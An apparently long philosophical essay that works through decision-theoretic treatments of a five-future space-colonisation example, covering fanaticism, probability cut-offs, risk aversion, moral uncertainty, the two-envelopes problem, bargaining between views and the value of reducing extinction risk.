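A better argument concerns lives that nobody can affect. Suppose a donor must choose between a modest project with a tiny chance of creating a few happy lives and an ambitious one that is a trillion times as likely to succeed and would create a trillion times as many. The ambitious project seems obviously better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy will contain the same few happy lives in exactly those cases where the ambitious project would succeed. If the donor counts everyone, the modest project gives a slightly higher chance that at least a few happy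 lives will exist, and the ambitious project gives a slightly lower chance of vastly more. Beckstead and Thomas point out that in some cases like this a timid donor can't call the ambitious project better, so her judgment depends on people in another galaxy whom her choice will not affect.

This argument relies on *separability*, the principle that if two options leave distant events the same, those events should not affect which option is better. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that separability can't be right in general if only the number of happy lives matters. His proof uses a coin that is flipped until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if the first heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but create one fewer life in each outcome, so W is better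 than either.

We can link the lotteries with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates a single life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. The table shows the outcomes when the extra coin lands heads.

| First heads in the main game | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Flip 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Flip 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 |

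X and Y together always create exactly twice as many lives as W, so running X here and Y in a distant galaxy is just as good as running W in both places. But separability implies that replacing X with W here is an improvement, and so is replacing Y with W there. Running W in both places would then be better than running X here and Y there, which contradicts their being equally good.

Russell accepts that separability might still hold for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and this restricted version is enough to support fanaticism. He doubts that anyone can justify it without also supporting the general version. He does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

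Fanaticism also has problems of its own. Anyone who accepts it can construct a game like W that is better than every one of its possible prizes. Whatever she wins, she would rather hand back the prize and play again. And if a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than a certain good, a tiny chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and who can use their resources to build a utopia or to research ways of creating infinite value. Fanatics among them would put nearly everything into the research, and would keep going until they were certain that infinite value was impossible.

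So fanaticism is an awkward basis for hoping for D. If every tiny chance of a vast good counts, D's 1,000 units hardly matter compared with even the smallest chance of infinite happiness. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this might not change much in practice, because a large and flourishing civilisation would be the most likely to find infinite value, if such value exists. But the main reason to want D would then be that it might lead to infinite value, rather than the 1,000 units it contains.

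### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton has revived the idea. Applied to the example, with equal weight on happiness and suffering, it gives these totals:

| Ignore futures with a probability below | Futures ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | None | +8.355 |
| 0.5% | E | +9.355 |
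| 2% | D and E | −0.645 |

A cut-off of one in a million is enough to deal with Pascal's mugger, but it leaves the case for D unchanged. To stop D from dominating, someone has to ignore a 1% chance. The cut-off of 0.5% is the most troubling for suffering-focused views, because it keeps all the happiness in D and discards a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 units of suffering.

Monton defends cut-offs on the grounds that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long series of independent gambles, but nobody lives long enough for gambles at extreme odds to average out. Wilkinson replies that this reasoning may suit someone planning her own life, but the state of the world depends on countless decisions by many people, and across all of them the gambles do average out. His reply is less convincing for D. If a million people each give up something to make D more likely, they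 are all betting on the same event, and they all lose if it doesn't happen. The gambles would average out only if many separate civilisations faced the same choice.

The philosopher Nick Smith offers another defence. People have limited time and can't assign exact probabilities, so any decision rule has to allow them a margin of error. Since they may ignore outcomes with zero probability, they must also be free to ignore those with probability close to zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error as well. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and so on until we may ignore everything.

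Cut-offs have a more basic defect: the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose we split D into a future of hedonium (0.4%), a future of rich human-like lives (0.3%) and a mixture of the two (0.3%), each with 1,000 units of happiness. All three now fall below a 0.5% cut-off, and the total drops from +9.355 to −0.645, although no one's beliefs or values have changed. If we instead treat B and D as a single "good future" with a 31% chance, D's happiness still counts even under a 2% cut-off. And if we describe every future in full detail, each has a tiny probability, so the cut-off excludes them all.

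Beckstead and Thomas fix this with a rule they call *tail discounting*. A person ranks the outcomes from worst to best, trims a fixed amount of probability from each end, and averages the rest. She looks at the trimmed outcomes only to break ties. The result no longer depends on how she divides up D, because all versions of D lie at the top of the ranking.

If she trims 0.5% from each end of the example, she removes half of D's probability, all of E's and a little of C's:

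(0.005 × 1,000 + 0.30 × 1 − 0.185 × 5) ÷ 0.99 ≈ +4.4

If she trims 2%, she removes all of D and gets about −0.6. The sign changes at about 0.94%, so a person who trims 0.9% welcomes the prospect and one who trims 1% rejects it, though nobody has a good reason to choose one figure over the other.

Beckstead and Thomas don't recommend the rule. Close to the threshold, it makes a chance of creating 10^80 lives no better than a chance of creating one life, if the chance of creating the one life is a trillionth of a percentage point higher. It does not even rule out fanatical-looking gambles, since for any certain good, a large enough prize would still justify giving it up for a chance just above the threshold.

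### Risk aversion

Many people prefer a modest certainty to a gamble with a higher average payoff. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule for people who care more about how badly things might go than expected value allows. To value a gamble, a person starts with the value of the worst outcome. She then moves up through the other outcomes in order, adding each one's improvement over the last, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected value, the weight is the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. On Buchak's rule, she adjusts that probability according to her attitude to risk. If she squares it, for example, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%.

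In the five-future example, the worst outcome is E, at −1,000. The steps up from there are:

| Step | Improvement | Chance of doing at least this well | Chance squared | Weighted improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E to C | 995 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 993.01 |
| C to A | 5 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 3.28 |
| A to B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.0961 | 0.10 |
| B to D | 999 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

The weighted improvements add up to about 996.5, so the prospect is worth about −1,000 + 996.5 = −3.5. A person who squares her probabilities will therefore prefer the certainty of A, the future without colonisation, which is worth 0, even if she gives happiness and suffering equal weight. In effect, she treats D's 1% chance as 0.01% and E's 0.1% chance as 0.2%.

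Squaring each probability is fairly severe, but the total turns negative with a much milder adjustment, once she raises each probability to a power of about 1.32. Someone that cautious would value a 50% chance of saving 100 people the same as saving 40 for certain, which is not a strange preference.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used a rule of this kind to argue that a risk-averse utilitarian may have reason to hasten human extinction rather than prevent it. The figures of −3.5 and 0 show how that could follow. But if there were even a 0.2% chance that aliens or an uncontrolled AI would create a future like E after us, extinction would score about −4, which is worse than −3.5. The more risk-averse a person is, the more weight she must give that possibility.

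Zhao gives a more general reply in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Over a long series of decisions, good and bad luck tend to even out, so all but the most risk-averse people would want us to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This argument is strong for a charity choosing among hundreds of separate projects, but it applies less well to colonisation, which may happen only once.

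Buchak's rule also does not rule out fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas note that the rule shrinks D's weight but leaves it above zero, so a large enough D still outweighs the rest. In the example, the total becomes positive if D holds more than about 36,000 units and nothing else changes. If D and E grow together, the total gets worse, because the squared rule gives E twenty times D's weight.

Economists usually describe risk aversion differently, with a curve on which each extra unit of value adds less *utility* than the one before. Decision-makers then maximise expected utility instead of expected value. This avoids fanaticism only if the curve levels off completely, and the arithmetic is then the same as for a ceiling on value. With limits of +10 and −10, the example again comes to −0.555.

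Wilkinson objects that the verdict then depends on scale. If all five futures shrank to a hundredth of their size, D and E would just reach the limits, and the total would be about +0.08. The same prospect would be good in a small universe and bad in a large one, which Wilkinson finds absurd because the ratios between the futures are the same in both.

Beckstead and Thomas show that such limits can also make people far too cautious in everyday gambles. Suppose you can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion happy years come close enough to the upper limit, the limit implies that you should choose the first, to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

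A lower limit instead encourages recklessness about disasters. Someone who thinks that suffering beyond a certain amount adds nothing would let E become a thousand times worse to make it very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than timidity about happiness, and anyone with suffering-focused sympathies will agree.

### How uncertainty about the rest of the universe changes the answer

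Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to explain why expected value works in most cases without requiring people to follow it in all of them. He starts from the weaker principle that we should not choose a *stochastically dominated* option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Even people who reject expected value generally accept this principle.

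On its own, this principle settles very little. Suppose one option guarantees future B, worth 1 unit, and the other gives a 1% chance of D and otherwise nothing. Neither option dominates, because the first is more likely to reach 1 unit but only the second can reach 2.

But the value of the universe also depends on things that we can't affect, such as life in distant galaxies, and we know very little about them. Suppose we describe that background with a *Cauchy distribution*, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are much more likely than on the ordinary one. Say it is centred on zero, with a 50% chance that the background lies between −100 and +100. We can then ask how much each option raises the chance that the universe as a whole reaches a total of zero or more:

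- **B for certain** makes the difference only if the background falls short by 1 unit or less. The chance of that is about 0.3%.
- **A 1% chance of D** makes the difference if D happens and the background falls short by 1,000 units or less. The chance of both is about 1% × 47%, or 0.5%.

The gamble does better at every level, including zero, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. If the gamble is instead a one-in-a-billion chance of something far larger than D, it can make the difference in at most one case in a billion, while B still does so in 0.3% of cases. Neither option then dominates, and on Tarsney's view a person may choose either. For a gamble at those odds to dominate, the background would have to be about 10 million times more spread out.

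Tarsney's argument therefore supports expected value for moderate probabilities and leaves people free to refuse gambles at extreme odds. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about how many planets have life is large enough that we must take many gambles with odds of one in a billion, and probably some at longer odds. A 1% chance of D is far higher than one in a billion.

The argument can also be used against Pettigrew. If the background has a 50% chance of lying between −1,000 and +1,000, the five-future prospect stochastically dominates a future without colonisation, and Buchak's rule never favours a dominated option. A person who squares her probabilities therefore has to prefer colonisation when she considers the universe as a whole, even though she gets −3.5 when she considers only what humanity does. To reject colonisation, she would have to care only about the part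 of the universe that humanity can affect.

This argument depends on the shape of the probability distribution. If extremely bad backgrounds were much less likely than the Cauchy distribution implies, the safe option would be better at avoiding the worst totals, and the gamble would no longer dominate. The argument also assumes that values in different galaxies add up, which people who believe value has a ceiling may deny.

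Wilkinson thinks the dependence on the background is a reason to accept fanaticism outright. Suppose someone would refuse a certain long-odds gamble if she knew the value of everything else. Because she is unsure about the past, including what life was like in the ancient Indus Valley, stochastic dominance may require her to accept it. She could spend years studying the Indus civilisation, and she knows in advance that she will then refuse the gamble whatever she learns. Yet until she has done the research, she has to accept it. A fanatic avoids this problem because she accepts the gamble both before and after the research.

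Russell replies that fanatics face the same problem in other cases. Suppose a fanatic compares two independent coin games like lottery W, and the second pays slightly better. Before anyone plays, she prefers the second. But once she learns what the second game paid, she will wish she had the first, whatever the amount, because the unplayed game is better than any particular prize. She too knows that she will change her mind whatever she learns. So Wilkinson can't use this kind of inconsistency to show that fanaticism is the better view unless he can explain why it matters in his case and not in Russell's.

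### When the probabilities are too vague to use

All these rules need a probability, and nobody has measured the chance of D or E. Some philosophers think that when there is this little evidence, a person should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. On one common rule, an option is better than another only if it is better under every set of probabilities in that range.

Suppose someone thinks D's probability could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, and E's anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, with A's probability changing to offset them. At *w* = 1, the total ranges from about −10 to about +49, so she can't say whether the prospect is better or worse than an empty universe. Cut-offs wouldn't help her, because both 0.5% and 2% lie inside her range for D.

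She might know more about how D and E are related than about either alone. If she is confident that D is always ten times as likely as E, the total is positive whenever D's probability is above about 0.07%, which is true across nearly all of her range.

A related problem, *cluelessness*, is that any act has consequences nobody can foresee. Hilary Greaves distinguishes cases where those consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so we can ignore them, from cases where we have serious reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Work that makes D more likely may belong to the second, harder kind, because it could also give extortionists a reason to threaten E.

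Beckstead and Thomas point out that cluelessness is worst for people who accept fanaticism. For them, an inconceivably small change in the probability of an infinite payoff can determine which act is best, and it often seems impossible to say whether an act raises or lowers that probability. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities avoids some of this cluelessness, but she still has to decide whether the chance of D is 1% or 0.1%.

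In work published since 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that the difficulty is more fundamental, because we are *unaware* of many of the outcomes that matter. We may have only a vague description that covers very different possibilities, or we may never have thought of an outcome at all, in which case we can't give it a precise probability.

The five-future example leaves out this possibility. Suppose we add a sixth future, "something nobody has thought of", and move 5 percentage points of probability to it from A. If its average value could be anything from −1,000 to +1,000, it could change the total by up to 50 units in either direction. An average of about −167 would cancel the whole +8.355.

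If we were completely ignorant, we could reasonably count the unknown as zero, because we would have no reason to expect it to be bad rather than good. But we know that advanced civilisations would have unusual powers to create both happiness and suffering, and we have conflicting evidence about which they would create more of.

A person who accepts all this still has to choose. If neither option is better, she is free to support colonisation, oppose it or put her efforts elsewhere, and refusing to estimate the probabilities does not make any of these choices safer than the others. The range may also narrow when she considers a specific question, such as whether a particular safeguard would make suffering like that in C less likely.

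## How to decide when unsure which moral view is right

The five-future prospect is worth +8.355 if happiness and suffering count equally, −33.331 if *w* is 20, and −1.945 if only miserable new lives count. Few people who have studied these views feel certain of any of them. Someone who splits her *credence*, or degree of belief, evenly between *w* = 1 and *w* = 20 would still have to decide whether to hope that humanity colonises space.

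### Counting stakes as well as credences

The simplest policy is to follow whichever view seems most likely. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. In it, Jenny has 51% credence in one moral theory and 49% in another, and she has three options.

| Option | Value on the 51% theory | Value on the 49% theory | Weighted average |
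|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | −100 | 2 |
| Y | −100 | 100 | −2 |
| Z | 99 | 99 | 99 |

If Jenny follows her favourite theory, she chooses X. She then accepts a 49% chance of doing something terrible for one extra point, even though Z is nearly perfect on both theories.

The last column shows her result from *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. For each option, she multiplies its value on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop this rule in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). It treats doubt about morality the way expected value treats doubt about facts. People lock their bikes even when theft is unlikely, because losing a bike is much worse than having to lock it. Similarly, a theory she thinks is probably false can determine what she should do if much more is at stake on that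 theory than on the others.

### Why large populations favour the total view

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, work out what the rule implies for space colonisation. Suppose that settling 100,000 planets would cost the people alive at the time 10% of their quality of life for a century. Each colony lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of the Earth's population and half its quality of life. If one unit is a century of life on Earth, the sums are:

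- Benefit: 100,000 colonies × 2,000 centuries × 1/10 × 1/2 = 10 million units
- Cost: 0.1 units

On a person-affecting view that ignores future people, only the cost of colonisation counts, while on the total view the benefit is 100 million times that cost. Helping someone already alive matters equally on both views, so it provides a natural common unit. Colonisation therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness for anyone whose credence in the total view is above about 1 in 100 million. If there were only 10 colonies lasting 1,000 years each, a credence of about 2% would be enough.

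The result does not depend on these particular numbers. On the total view, each extra colony adds as much value as the last, so the stakes have no limit. Colonisation may be a mistake on the average, variable-value and person-affecting views, but the size of that mistake has a fixed limit, however many colonies there are. With enough colonies, the total view determines the decision at any credence in it above zero. Greaves and Ord say it *overpowers* the other views.

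Strictly, the view that overpowers the rest is a blend of the total view and any critical-level views the person takes seriously. If she has 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 100, the expected values are the same as if she had 50% credence in a view with a critical level of 20. If each life in D, the happiness-optimised future, has a welfare of 80, then D is bad on the view with a critical level of 100 but good on the blend.

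Greaves and Ord accept that some overpowering would be absurd. For example, nobody should set cats on fire because of a minute credence that doing so is wonderful. But they think an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total or critical-level views, so following those views on colonisation is more like insuring a house. They are less comfortable that the rule leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, with lives barely above the blended critical level, even for someone with almost no credence in the views responsible. They compare this to Pascal's mugging and suggest that it may justify changing the rule for extreme cases without abandoning it elsewhere.

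### Suffering grows with population too

A rival view can resist being overpowered only if the badness it assigns to colonisation grows without limit. Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious view would meet this condition, but Rozendal points out that suffering-weighted views do. If a civilisation doubles in size and keeps the same mixture of happiness and suffering, the stakes double at both *w* = 1 and *w* = 20, so the ratio between the two views' stakes stays the same.

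The two views disagree whenever the ratio of happiness to suffering lies between their weights, a range Rozendal calls the *disagreement zone*. The five-future prospect is in this zone because its ratio, 4.8, lies between 1 and 20.

The Asymmetry, on which only miserable new lives count, is also hard to overpower. Its supporters and total utilitarians can agree on how bad a miserable life is, which gives them a natural common unit. The prospect totals −1.945 on the Asymmetry and +8.355 on the total view, so it is good in expectation for anyone whose credence in the total view is above about 19%. If D alone grows to a million units, the required credence falls to about 0.02%. But if E, the suffering-optimised future, grows to the same size, the required credence is about 10%, and it stays there however much further they grow together. The Greaves and Ord result therefore depends on happiness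 growing faster than suffering.

A large enough weight on suffering can reverse the result. Suppose a unit of happiness counts the same on every view, and someone splits her credence between *w* = 1 and one higher weight.

| Higher weight | Value of the prospect at that weight | Credence in it that makes the average negative |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −33.331 | 20% |
| 1,000 | About −2,183 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | About −2.2 million | 1 in 260,000 |

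On a lexical view, no finite amount of happiness can outweigh the suffering, so even a tiny credence in that view seems to decide the result. Rozendal sets such strict views aside as implausible and theoretically uninteresting. But implausibility is no reason to ignore a view under this rule, which is meant to let high stakes make up for low credence.

### The two-envelopes problem

The table above depends on the assumption that a unit of happiness counts the same on every view. Someone could just as well assume that a unit of suffering counts the same, and that people with a *w* of 20 give happiness a twentieth of the usual importance. With credence one half in each weight, the two assumptions lead to opposite answers.

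| What counts the same on both views | Value at *w* = 1 | Value at *w* = 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of happiness | +8.355 | 10.549 − 20 × 2.194 = −33.331 | −12.5 |
| A unit of suffering | +8.355 | 10.549 ÷ 20 − 2.194 = −1.667 | +3.3 |

Dividing every value by 20 changes none of the choices that a person with a *w* of 20 would make, so we can't learn from her behaviour which row is right. The first row is equivalent to using an average *w* of 10.5 and the second to using about 1.9, and the break-even weight of 4.8 lies between them. Using suffering as the common unit also limits the influence of extreme weights. Even a strict negative utilitarian's total is only −2.194, so someone would need about 79% credence in that view before the average turned negative.

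The difficulty resembles an old puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another. Someone picks one at random and reasons that the other is equally likely to hold twice as much or half as much. That averages 1.25 times as much, so she concludes that she should switch. After switching, she could reason the same way and switch back. Her mistake is to treat the amount in her envelope as a fixed unit, although it is the smaller amount in one case and the larger in the other.

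In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that the moral version has no such solution. He imagines that we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human (an outdated figure, as he notes), and that we give equal probability to counting animals equally and to counting them by neurons. If we set the value of helping the human at 1, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or ½, an average of 1.25, so we should help the elephants. If we instead set the value of helping the two elephants at 1, helping the human is worth either ½ or 2, also an average of 1.25, so we should help the human.

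If we were unsure only about how much an elephant feels, we could safely fix the human's pain at 1 and average our estimates of the elephant's. But averaging is a problem when we are unsure which scale of value to use, because no fact determines how to convert between the scales. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, which defends a project that estimates how much animals' welfare counts, accepts that some ways of averaging are wrong for this reason but denies that the project relies on them.

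The same distinction can justify some of the calculations about *w*. Suppose a person is sure that equal amounts of happiness and suffering matter equally, but thinks the suffering in these futures might be 20 times as intense as she had assumed. She should use the first row, which gives an average of −12.5. If she instead suspects that the happiness might be only a twentieth as intense as she had assumed, she should use the second row, which gives +3.3. But if she knows how intense both are and doubts only how much they matter, neither row is better justified than the other.

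Arguments about *s-risks*, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, can go wrong in the same way. *S-risks* (2017), published by the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), introduced the idea to a wider audience. One might argue that if there is a 50% chance that a future with suffering on that scale is two million times as bad as extinction, it must be at least a million times as bad in expectation. Suppose someone making this argument thinks there is a 50% chance that the two are equally bad, and that her doubt is about values. If she instead uses the badness of that future as her unit, extinction is about half as bad on average. That makes the future about twice as bad as extinction rather than a million times as bad, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

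Averaging over the possible units doesn't help either. Greaves and Ord describe an approach in which each moral view comes in several versions, some with higher stakes than others, and a person divides her credence among them. Suppose she gives half her credence to the *w* = 1 total, fixed at +8.355, and splits the other half equally between two versions of the *w* = 20 total, −33.331 and −1.667. The average is about −4.6. If she instead fixes the *w* = 20 total at −1.667 and splits the other half equally between two versions of the *w* = 1 total, +8.355 and a twentieth of that, +0.418, the average is about +1.4. The sign depends on which view she holds fixed, so she still faces the original problem of choosing a unit.

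### Rules that do without a common unit

Following one's favourite theory avoids the problem because it requires no comparison between theories. But if two views have 50% credence each, this rule gives no answer, and at 51% one follows the likelier view entirely. The result also depends on how we divide up the theories. Suppose someone has 40% credence in *w* = 1 and 20% each in 10, 15 and 20. Her favourite is *w* = 1, so she welcomes the prospect although she is 60% sure it is bad. If she counts the three higher weights as one "suffering-focused" theory, she rejects it. Greaves and Ord add that someone who follows this rule has no reason to find out what her second-favourite theory implies, even if she finds it almost as credible.

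Such a person can also do badly by the standards of every view she takes seriously. Suppose her favourite alternates yearly between two views, and each year she accepts something that is 1 unit better on that year's favourite and 10 units worse on the other. After two years, she has lost 9 units on each.

*Variance normalisation* gives each theory equal influence by rescaling its values so that all theories have the same spread over some set of options. A theory then gains no influence just by using large numbers. In the example, we can calculate the standard deviation of the five futures' values at each weight, counting each future equally, then divide each view's total for the prospect by that view's standard deviation.

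| Futures used to measure the spread | Spread at *w* = 1 | Spread at *w* = 20 | Average of the rescaled totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 632 | 8,098 | +0.005 |
| A to D | 434 | 453 | −0.027 |

The prospect is the same in both rows and still includes a 0.1% chance of E. If we leave E out when we measure the spread, perhaps because nobody would choose it, the sign changes. If we include only the prospect and an empty universe, the two views tie exactly, and any difference in credence, however small, decides between them, as it does for someone who follows her favourite theory.

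Rozendal thinks that variance normalisation is elegant in theory but hard to apply, because nobody knows the full range of possible futures or how much each should count. A simpler rule gives each theory's best option a 1 and its worst a 0, but it fails if a theory has no best or worst option. Tomasik objects that the rule would also favour selfishness, because it is much easier to move one's own life some distance towards its best possible state than to do the same for all animals on Earth.

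He prefers to imagine a *moral parliament*, in which factions represent the views a person finds plausible and bargain over how she uses her resources. If seats are allocated by credence, a view with 1% of her credence gets 1% of the seats, however high the stakes are on that view. This limits the power of lexical views without excluding them.

A simple majority vote would bring back the favourite-theory problem, since a faction with 51% of the seats would win every time. One remedy is to settle disputes by a lottery in which each faction's chance of winning equals its share of the seats. Delegates who dislike the risk of losing then have a reason to compromise. Another is to divide the budget, but this can be wasteful. If half of a person's donations promote colonisation and the other half oppose it, the two halves can cancel out. A parliament works better when the factions care about different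 things and can concede on issues that matter little to them.

### Gains from trade

People who disagree about the future can also make such bargains with each other. Classical utilitarians mostly want D, while nearly all of what a person with a *w* of 20 fears comes from the neglected workers in C and from E. Both might accept a future of happy worlds built under strict guarantees against extreme suffering.

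Suppose the guarantees would prevent 90% of the cases in which C or E would have come about, leaving those resources unused as in A, but would also use up a fifth of the happiness in D. If the two sides can't agree, suppose each has an even chance of getting its way. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.)

| Outcome | Value at *w* = 1 | Value at *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No colonisation | 0 | 0 |
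| Colonisation without guarantees | +8.36 | −33.33 |
| Even chance of either | +4.18 | −16.67 |
| Colonisation with guarantees | +8.11 | +2.91 |

Under the deal, the classical utilitarian keeps 97% of what she would have gained by winning outright, and the person with a *w* of 20 does better than if she had kept the universe empty. Each compares numbers only within her own column, so they need no common unit. The deal also helps a person who is unsure which of the two views is right. Colonisation with guarantees is good on both views, so the average is positive whichever unit she chooses.

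Even someone with a lexical view could accept the deal, because with the thresholds assumed earlier, it reduces expected extreme suffering from about 0.55 units in an open contest to 0.11. She would still prefer an empty universe, because some extreme suffering remains.

These gains are large because of the assumption that guarantees require giving up little compared with what they protect. Some disagreements offer no such gains. If one group wants hedonium and another wants rich human-like lives, and both value each galaxy as much as the last, dividing the galaxies equally gives each group the same expected value as tossing a coin for all of them. The groups may still prefer to divide the galaxies if they dislike risk, or if they can find a future that is fairly good by both standards.

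Bargaining power also matters. If classical utilitarians could colonise space without anyone's consent, they would start from +8.36 and have no reason to accept +8.11. They would still adopt guarantees if doing so sacrificed less than about 17% of D, because they also value preventing C and E. Above that threshold, people who worry about suffering would have to offer something in return, such as political support or help making the guarantees work.

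A deal about distant galaxies is also hard to enforce. Nobody on Earth could inspect a colony a billion light years away or punish it for breaking its promises, so the guarantees would have to be built into the AI governing it from the start. If people can't verify that before launch, those who fear extreme suffering would be giving up their opposition in exchange for a promise. Others will refuse to bargain because they think it wrong to help create beings who might suffer terribly, even if refusing leads to a worse outcome.

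Threats can make matters worse than if nobody had tried to bargain. If someone carried out a threat to raise E's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, a classical utilitarian would lose 1 unit, but a person with a *w* of 20 would lose 20 by her own reckoning, which makes her an attractive target for extortion. The parties could remove the reward for making threats by agreeing to measure everyone's gains against what would have happened if nobody had made any. But they would need some way to tell a threat from an honest statement of what one side would do without a deal, and to keep to the agreement when someone is ready to carry out a threat.

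## From the value of a future to the value of an action

Someone with a *w* of 20 values the five-future prospect at −33.331, but nobody can accept or refuse the whole prospect. Donors, researchers and governments can only make some futures slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. To value an action, we multiply the change in each future's probability by that future's value and add up the results. An action can therefore be well worth taking even if the future looks bad overall, and someone who thinks the future looks wonderful may still have better uses for her money than raising the chance that there is a future.

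### Three small shifts

Suppose that three actions each move 0.01 percentage points of probability, or 1 in 10,000.

- The first moves it from A, the future without colonisation, to colonisation in general. B, C, D and E share the gain in proportion to the chances they already have.
- The second moves it from B to D, so that a civilisation that would have flourished in the ordinary way optimises for happiness instead.
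- The third moves it from E to A, so that space stays empty instead of filling with deliberate suffering.

| Shift of 0.01 percentage points | Value at *w* = 1 | Value at *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A to colonisation in general | +0.0017 | −0.0067 |
| B to D | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| E to A | +0.1 | +2 |

The two views disagree about whether the first shift is good but agree that the other two are, although preventing E matters 20 times as much at the higher weight. Even a strict negative utilitarian approves of moving probability from B to D, because B contains a little suffering and D contains none.

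The first shift is worth relatively little to the classical utilitarian, because only 2% of the probability that leaves A reaches D, and most of the rest goes to B and C. She gains about 60 times as much by steering a civilisation that will colonise space anyway, or by preventing E, as by making colonisation more likely.

### Whether equal shifts are equally easy

That comparison assumes that shifting a probability by 0.01 percentage points takes the same effort for every outcome, which is doubtful. A has a 50% chance, so the first shift changes that chance by 1 part in 5,000. E has only a 0.1% chance, so the third shift removes a tenth of it. Suppose instead that a given effort changes the chance of any outcome by the same proportion, say a tenth.

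| Change | Probability moved | Value at *w* = 1 | Value at *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A becomes a tenth less likely | 5 points, to colonisation | +0.84 | −3.3 |
| D becomes a tenth more likely | 0.1 points, from B | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| E becomes a tenth less likely | 0.01 points, to A | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| C becomes a tenth less likely | 1.89 points, to B | +0.11 | +2.2 |

For the classical utilitarian, survival is now worth about eight times as much as preventing E. For the person with a *w* of 20, ending the neglect of digital workers in C matters as much as preventing deliberate suffering. The signs are the same as before, but the priorities depend on how hard each change is to bring about, which nobody knows precisely.

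It is also unclear which futures become more likely when someone reduces the risk of extinction. A forum post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, starts from a typical calculation, which multiplies the reduction in risk that a dollar should buy, about 2 in 10 trillion, by an expected future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives. The result is about 3 × 10^39 lives per dollar. This assumes that vast futures gain their full share of the probability that extinction loses. The author thinks that most of it goes to worlds only slightly better than early extinction, such as one in which the last human dies a year later. Similarly, a pen that disappears from your desk while you are out for ten minutes is probably still somewhere in your home, although the speed of light would allow it to be almost 180 million kilometres away.

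In the example, a shift from early extinction to a longer stay on Earth would be worth nothing, because both belong to A. But the pen is an imperfect comparison, because it has to pass through nearby places to reach distant ones, whereas a future can be vastly valuable without first being slightly valuable. If somebody deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, humanity has much the same chance of colonising space as it would have had without the asteroid. The objection is more convincing if humanity would then face another danger.

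### When the danger continues

Suppose humanity needs ten more centuries to colonise space and faces a 20% risk of extinction in each. Preventing extinction this century leads to colonisation only if people also survive the other nine, and the chance of that is about 13%. An action that cuts this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points therefore raises the chance of colonisation by only about 0.0013 percentage points.

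Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines this problem with a simple model devised by Ord. Each century of human existence has a fixed value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand times as much.

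If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone, it adds *f* × *r* to the chance of surviving the century. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth *v* ÷ *r*. The two *r*'s cancel, so the action is worth *f* × *v*. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. But a cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher, so one point off a 20% risk is worth a tenth as much as one point off a 2% risk.

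Adamczewski (2017) also built a simple model of the question in *The expected value of the long-term future*. The work of all three writers suggests that the more dangerous later centuries are, the less there is to gain by surviving this one. By contrast, people who think that extinction is likely usually take this as a reason to make preventing it the top priority.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people will live in them. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if a century's value stays constant, grows linearly with time, or grows with the square of time.

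| Growth in value | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5,000,000*v* |

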